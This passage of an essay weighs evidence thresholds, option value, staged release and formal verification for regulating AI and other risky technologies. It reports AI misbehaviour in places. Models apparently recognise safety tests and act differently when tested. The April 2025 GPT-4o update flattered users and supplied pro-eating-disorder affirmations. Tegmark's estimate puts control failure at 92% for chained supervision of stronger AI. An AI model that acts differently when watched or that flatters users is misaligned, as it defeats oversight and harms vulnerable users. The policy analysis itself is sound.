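A government could instead set a maximum probability of disaster. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark wanted companies to copy the calculations made before the first atomic test. He calls the probability of losing control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quoted him telling companies that "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'".

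Compton's figure is a poor model for such a calculation because it probably wasn't calculated. Sources also disagree about its size. Pearl Buck reported three in a million, while dev.ua gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Even a limit of three in a million would allow 24,000 expected deaths among eight billion people.

Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to calculate how often control would fail under a plan in which a trusted AI system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. In their most optimistic scenario, Tegmark said, control failed 92% of the time. The figure is so high partly because every step has to work. A chain of ten independent steps that each worked 78% of the time would fail about 92% of the time. To reduce that risk to one in 10,000, each step would have to work 99.999% of the time.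 The 92% figure is a useful warning about relying on this plan, but other methods of control might do better or worse.

Tegmark's preferred example is nuclear power. He says that before companies may build a reactor, they must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, combine the results, and compare them with decades of operating experience. They have neither failure rates nor operating experience for superintelligence. Ball's 0.01% happens to equal the yearly limit for a reactor, but a meltdown would kill far fewer people than a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

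| Threshold | What a government would have to specify | Current evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | The voters, the level of risk they vote on and the share who must agree | 38% of researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Experts may share a mistake |
| Public buy-in | The countries, the question and the share who must agree | 64% of Americans polled in 2025 were "not bought in" | Answers depend on wording |
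| Numerical limit | The event, the period, the maximum probability and the method of calculation | Estimates from about 0.01% to over 90% | No record of past cases can check the estimate |

Surveys can measure consensus, but a consensus can be wrong. Tegmark himself recalls that most professors he knew were wrong about how soon AI would master language. A numerical limit on risk is more precise, but it can give false confidence. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a 1% chance that its method is flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The total risk is then about one in 1,000, according to a formula from Ord and colleagues.

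The two approaches work better together. Elected politicians could set the maximum risk, and a panel chosen in advance could judge whether the evidence showed that a project's risk was below it, allowing for mistakes in the argument. The panel would then have a definite claim to vote on, and it could judge risks for which no failure rate exists. But if its members disagreed as widely as Ball and Tegmark do, they would not reach a consensus that a project met any limit low enough to reassure the public, and the prohibition would stay.

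## When waiting for evidence pays

Banning a technology until its developers show that it is safe means giving up whatever good it would have done in the meantime. The usual economic account of when this is worthwhile comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody could restore it afterwards and people would learn more about its value over time. If officials preserve the area, they can still decide to develop it once they know more. Preservation therefore has an additional value, which a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

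Waiting for evidence can have option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open while information that could change it is still arriving. Economists often call Arrow and Fisher's version "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the consequences are uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and there is a chance to learn more.

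### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case it yields benefits of 10 a year for 20 years. Otherwise it yields nothing and does irreversible damage of 1,500. A benefit counts the same whenever it arrives.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,500 | 30 |
| Wait two years for a perfect test, then deploy if safe | 0.9 × 180 | 162 |
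| Wait two years, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.9 × 180 − 0.1 × 1,500 | 12 |

Waiting loses 18 on average, but the test avoids an expected loss of 150. That 150 is the option value, the difference between waiting with the test and waiting without it. An official who ignored the possibility of learning would compare 30 with 12 and deploy at once.

Deploying now gains an extra 20 if the technology is harmless and loses 1,500 if it isn't, so waiting for the test is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 1.3%. The 10% estimate therefore doesn't have to be accurate. If nobody can estimate the chance at all, maximin and the regret rule also favour waiting.

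A company might decide differently. If it kept all the benefits and paid for none of the damage, it would expect 180 from deploying now and 162 from waiting. Waiting would be more profitable only if the company had to pay more than 180 of the 1,500 in damage.

### Imperfect tests and harms that can be stopped

Real tests miss some dangers. If a test never rejects a harmless technology but catches only a share s of harmful ones, waiting for it is worth

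162 − 150 × (1 − s) = 12 + 150s

This is more than 30 if s is above 0.12, so waiting is worthwhile if the test catches more than 12% of dangers. If the test catches every danger but also rejects some harmless technologies, waiting is worthwhile as long as it rejects no more than about 81% of the harmless ones.

These requirements are lenient because the possible damage is 75 times the benefit lost in two years. Even waiting 16 years for a perfect test would be better than deploying now. But each year of waiting loses 9 in benefit on average, so if the evidence never comes, a ban that waits for it eventually gives up the whole benefit.

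The answer changes if people can stop the harm. If they could do so at a total cost of 50, deploying now would be worth

0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 50 = 175

which beats the 162 from waiting. Deploying now is better as long as stopping the harm costs less than 180. Driverless cars are closer to this case, since a regulator can take a faulty fleet off the road, and in RAND's simulations waiting for near-perfect cars never reduced deaths.

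### Collingridge's dilemma

The cost of stopping a harm tends to rise as a technology spreads. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the example, stopping the harm might cost 50 in the first year and 500 in the tenth. Deploying now would then be better if the harm appeared in the first year, but waiting for the test would be better if the harm took ten years to appear.

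In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans compares technologies that were easier and harder to replace. Governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants, although the substitutes cost more at first. Light-water nuclear reactors were harder to replace. Engineers chose the design for submarines, companies then invested in it for power stations, and heavy-water reactors, which were probably safer, fell behind. Late control is therefore possible, but it is easier when a substitute is ready.

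*Radical Optionality* describes the same dilemma for AI, whose abilities can advance within months, and recommends building the capacity now to govern AI, however the technology turns out. The example gives a rough idea of what such capacity could be worth. If no test is coming, being able to stop the harm for 50 raises the value of deployment from 30 to 175, so it would be worth paying up to 145 for that ability in advance. Collingridge similarly advised people to prefer decisions they can correct cheaply.

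### Staged release

A limited release can provide evidence that a laboratory test can't. Suppose a regulator allows 5% of users to have the technology for two years, which reveals whether it is harmful, and lets everyone else have it only if it is safe. A harmless technology yields 1 during the pilot and 180 afterwards. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, a harmful one does damage of 75 during the pilot. The staged release is worth

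0.9 × 181 − 0.1 × 75 ≈ 155

This is almost as good as waiting for a perfect test. But if even a small release causes the whole harm, as a gene drive might, the value falls to

0.9 × 181 − 0.1 × 1,500 ≈ 13

If a pilot carries the full risk of deployment, deploying to everyone would be better than running the pilot, because the pilot delays most of the benefit. A pilot can also be too small to reveal anything, like a test of solar geoengineering whose effect can't be distinguished from ordinary variation in the weather.

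In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) derive a rule of this kind from a model in which AI developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its system to everyone or only to a limited group. After seeing the results of a limited release, the regulator either permits a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

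The usual economic remedy, a tax equal to the expected harm, fails in their model because the right tax depends on how dangerous the developer believes its system to be, which the regulator can't observe. They point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that companies sometimes run pilots voluntarily. Their model assumes that harm to society is proportional to the number of users, so it doesn't cover cases where a few users could cause great harm.

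### Why economists disagree about going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. The disaster, if there is one, appears at a random time that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and note that Arrow and Fisher assumed it too.

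In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. It would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one slightly less likely to be coming. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

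If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This is partly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and partly because faster growth moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay matters less. The worked example shows the same pattern if the benefits last 200 years and the possible damage is 15,000. A two-year wait still loses only 18, but the test now avoids an expected loss of 1,500.

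These results depend on large damages. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The long delays also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting gives up almost no benefit in the early years. That assumption is doubtful for AI systems that already save their users time.

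Gans reached a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI. A society that waits therefore learns nothing, as in the case in the worked example where waiting is worth 12 and deploying now is worth 30. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

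The model has two periods. Let b be the benefit from full use in one period, d the damage in one period if AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight given to the second period. If people can stop using AI once they discover the harm, full use from the start is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

With b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, this is positive if μ is below about 32%. Without the second period, it would be positive only if μ were below 20%. Trying AI can therefore be right even when the first period has a negative expected value, because AI is used in the second period only if the first goes well.

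Gans also found a reason for caution when people can't stop using AI. In that case, with the same numbers, full use from the start is best only if the risk is below about 12%. At somewhat higher risks, society should begin with partial use.

Gans's assumption about learning is unfavourable to small pilots. If a release to 5% of users had only a 5% chance of revealing the danger, the staged release in the worked example would be worth about 20 instead of 155, which is less than deploying to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users reveal more than later ones. If the chance of learning were the square root of the share of users, which their formula allows, the same pilot would have a 22% chance of revealing the danger and would be worth about 45. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead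 of a pause. That advice makes most sense if small experiments reveal more than his own model implies.

Each assumption about learning fits some of AI's harms. Testers can discover before release whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, but nobody can observe its effect on elections or schools until many people use it. Some deployments are also easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers, but Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots that turn out to harm learning. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for irreversible harms that tests can find, and weakest for reversible ones that appear only in use. Irreversible harms that appear only in use are the hardest case, because waiting yields little evidence and deployment may be disastrous.

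In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how to regulate a company that learns privately as it develops a technology, when the regulator doesn't know how it will learn. They found that the policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee followed by a hard limit on development. The company pays nothing more as it approaches the limit, so the policy doesn't distort its decision to stop if it discovers a danger. It must stop at the limit, however confident it is, because otherwise it might remain just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, given the same information, would have stopped it.

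Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. The regulator caps how far the technology may spread at each date, and raises the cap or leaves it in place as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across the ways a company might learn. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. To set the cap for a real technology, the regulator would still need estimates of harm and benefit. The paper also leaves open who should decide and how to enforce the limit.

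They also note that going slowly gives people time to reduce the danger. In the worked example, waiting two years without running any test would be better than deploying now if safety work reduced the chance of harm from 10% to below about 8.9%.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models premature in hindsight, because we have since learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hindsight is also a poor guide to decisions about unlikely harms. In the worked example, people who deployed at once would see no harm nine times out of ten, even though waiting for the test was the better choice.

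### Rivals who do not wait

The calculations so far assume that waiting prevents the harm, but a rival company or country may deploy the technology anyway. Suppose there is a chance r that a rival does so during the two-year wait, takes all the benefits and exposes everyone to the danger. For a country that would bear the full damage, waiting is worth

162 × (1 − r) − 150r = 162 − 312r

If deploying first would secure the benefits, worth 30 after allowing for the danger, waiting is better only if r is below about 42%.

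If the two versions are equally safe, it doesn't matter to the world who deploys first. A rival's release is worth the same 30, so waiting does no damage, though it may achieve nothing. But if the rival's version had a 20% chance of harm, its release would be worth −140 to the world, and waiting would be better only if r was below about 44%. This reasoning is close to Anthropic's argument that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. That argument works only if deploying first keeps the rival's version off the market. If both versions go on sale, the careful company adds its own risk to the rival's.

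An imperfect agreement to wait can still make waiting the better choice. If it reduced the chance of a rival's release to 10%, waiting would be worth about 131 to the country, more than four times the value of deploying now.

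## Whether it matters that the technology is designed

Waiting for evidence is most useful when people cannot stop a harm once it starts. A company can correct a chatbot overnight, so designed technologies seem to have an advantage here over natural systems such as monsoons, which nobody can correct. This might be a reason to require less evidence before releasing software than before changing the climate.

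The argument confuses the technology with the system it affects. People designed most of the technologies that face strict evidence thresholds. Chemists knew the exact structure of thalidomide, but the structure alone did not reveal that the drug would damage developing limbs, which nobody had designed. Engineers could specify every rivet of an aircraft that sprays sulphur without learning what the spray would do to rain in India. Flight software is unusual because it mostly acts on an aircraft that engineers also designed, although the 737 MAX crashes depended on how pilots reacted. A chatbot affects its users and, through them, families, schools and elections. Design helps only if the danger lies in the technology itself, or if people can stop the harm by changing it.

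### What design makes possible

Engineers can compare a designed system with its specification, a statement of what it should do. They can also inspect its parts, run it in a sealed environment, alter it and withdraw it. A natural system such as a wetland or an immune system has no specification, and nobody can replace it with an earlier version.

Theory can replace much of the trial and error in making a designed technology safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the forces better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade, though better materials presumably helped too.

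Programmers can even prove some properties of software. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. A proof can cover them all, just as a proof about triangles covers triangles that nobody has drawn. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the head of a British research programme, cites an American military project that used proofs a decade ago to make software much more secure.

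Developers can also remove a danger instead of just measuring it, whereas a doctor can't redesign a patient's body to suit a drug. Feakins and colleagues, for example, suggest changing how a model is trained to limit its ability to help with biological and other weapons.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend mathematical guarantees to AI. They argue that tests alone provide too little assurance for dangerous systems, because testers may miss a serious fault. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

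- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what remains uncertain;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin and food change the patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the chance of a dangerous drop to stay below one in a million per day. Before the pump delivered a dose, the verifier would have to show that the dose met this requirement. If it couldn't, the pump would use a simpler rule. Nobody would need to understand how the AI chose the dose, because the verifier would check the dose itself.

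The patient's behaviour is harder to model than the pump. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They propose leaving the behaviour open instead, so the world model would allow any meal within a stated range rather than predict when the patient eats, and the proof would have to hold for every such meal. If the range is too wide, though, there may be no dose that satisfies the specification.

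### A proof covers only the modelled world

The main objection to this proposal is that a proof about a world model may not hold in the real world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal methods to guarantee that bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

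In the same way, if the patient began taking a drug that the world model left out, the proof for the insulin pump would still be mathematically correct, but the next dose could be dangerous. The proof must also match the pump as built, so *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges such evidence partly by how well the verified model matches the actual system.

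Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also allow for errors in it. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. For a 99% chance of no errors over 1,000 steps, the chance of error per step would have to be about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, establishing that figure would take 300,000 independent comparisons between the model and reality without an error.

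Guaranteed safe AI therefore still needs experiments, but they test the world model instead of the AI system. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Moving the problem can still be useful, because evidence about insulin and blood sugar remains valid when the manufacturer replaces the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of proofs said that AI systems are likely to become much better at mathematics. This would make proofs easier to produce, but it would not by itself reveal which facts about the patient the world model lacks.

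The objection is most serious when the danger depends on biology or human behaviour. The essay argues that to prove a new genetic sequence harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter replied that supporters had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine will not make any sequence on a list, but this would not protect against a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, also notes that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system.

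A formal specification can also fail to express what people meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually had correct syntax but often had the wrong meaning. A verifier could then correctly prove a claim that differs from the one people intended.

Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026, Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for modelling and proof, and is focusing first on cybersecurity. One idea was a formally verified firewall for systems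 such as power grids. A firewall is a sensible place to start because it mostly acts on other software, so people also designed much of the system it affects.

### Trained models

A frontier model is designed only in a loose sense. Its developers choose the training data, the method and the signals that reward some responses over others, but they do not write the rules the finished model follows. *Formal Verification is Overrated* considers even a small model, with a few billion weights, far too large for today's verification tools, so developers still depend mostly on tests, much as pharmacologists do with a new compound.

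A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses to test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools it can use and what others build around it. They add that the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form.

A mathematical proof can also show what developers cannot achieve. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt. The proof does not help attackers find those prompts, and NIST explains that developers can still make a system hard to exploit. But they have to keep looking for weaknesses after release.

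Tests of trained models also have the weakness seen with Astra, which often suspected that it was being tested and might have behaved differently otherwise. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which weakens the evidence from those tests. A test can make a model look either more or less safe than it is in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models heeded warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a safety test than in roughly comparable real use.

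Drug researchers have a milder version of this problem, because patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better. Researchers therefore hide which treatment each patient receives. Realistic tests serve a similar purpose for AI.

### Evidence that expires

As with Waymo's cars, evidence about one version of a model becomes less reliable when the developer releases the next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Each version lasted about ten weeks on average. If a harm took six months to develop, OpenAI would have updated the model at least twice before anyone noticed, and researchers would struggle to tell which version caused it.

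Immediate harms are easier to study because so many people use the service. Longterm Wiki repeats OpenAI's figure of 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Even if each user had only one conversation a week, OpenAI would collect 3 million conversations in about an hour, enough to bound the rate of a harm at one in a million. But this evidence arrives after release, and somebody has to recognise the harm.

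A company can reuse evidence for a new version if it can show that the update doesn't affect the result. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change touches. Further training can change numbers throughout an AI model, so developers usually have to rerun the tests. They may also need new tests, because Infobae reports that a test setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

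### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests but made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI later thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

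The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

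The trial with users was not an independent check, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably contributed to the problem. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well on such ratings, however many people take part.

After the release, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an example reported by Bloomberg. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

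OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than five years.

OpenAI could restore the software, but a user who had stopped taking medicine or ended a marriage on the model's encouragement might be unable to undo the consequences. OpenAI's account gives no count of people harmed, and a few days of flattery probably did most users little damage. But if the update reached 100 million people and seriously harmed one in 100,000, it would have seriously harmed 1,000 of them. A trial of 10,000 users would have had only about a 10% chance of including anyone who would be seriously harmed.

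Withdrawing a model can also become harder once people are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and the company made the old model available again to paying customers within days.

OpenAI could have gathered better evidence before the April update. A test for sycophancy would probably have revealed the flattery, and OpenAI said it would add one to its release process. It also promised to let testers' doubts block a release and, in some cases, to try updates on volunteers first. These measures would reveal less about emotional dependence, which may take weeks to develop. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

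The thread also links to a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published the month before the update. About 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks while researchers measured effects such as loneliness and emotional dependence. A trial like this before each update could detect some of the slower harms, but it would take four of the roughly ten weeks between updates. OpenAI could reserve such trials for changes to the model's personality, or update the model less often.

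### Mirror-image organisms

Designing mirror-image bacteria down to their molecules would not make them safe. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms, and a bacterium built entirely from them might live and reproduce normally. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 scientists thought it would take at least another decade.

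In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror-image cells, warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror-image bacteria. They had no organism to test, so they reasoned from what biologists know about immunity and ecology. Immune systems often identify microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to recognise mirror-image bacteria. Viruses and other microbes that normally kill bacteria might also be unable to attack them. Mirror-image bacteria could not use many natural foods, but they might survive on simple nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. They could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

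The scientists recommended against creating these bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers can safely test parts of the argument, for example by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins, which cannot reproduce. But there is no safe way to test whether the whole organism would spread. Engineers might make the bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, but a mutation or another laboratory could remove that protection.

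The warning could be wrong, for instance if suitable nutrients are too scarce for mirror-image bacteria to compete. But the first direct evidence of whether it is right might come from an escape. Society would also lose relatively little by not making the bacteria, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without a living organism.

### What design, experiment and scale can show

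| Technology | What design can show | What experiment can show | What appears only at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The drug's structure and purity | Its common effects on patients | Rare side effects |
| Flight software | That the code meets its requirements | How pilots respond to simulated faults | Rare combinations of faults that nobody foresaw |
| Chatbot | That the surrounding software limits what it can access | Its responses to chosen prompts and its effects on volunteers | Rare harms to vulnerable users, and effects on schools or elections |
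| Mirror-image bacteria | Which molecules they would contain | How immune cells respond to individual mirror-image molecules | Whether they would spread through ecosystems |

Developers can renew some of this evidence much faster than the rest after an update. A computer can recheck many proofs within hours, and a company can often repeat an automated test overnight. A four-week user study takes just as long to repeat, and evidence from wide use doesn't exist until after release. A regulator could therefore approve routine updates using proofs and automated tests, but require a slower, staged release when an update might change how people think or behave.
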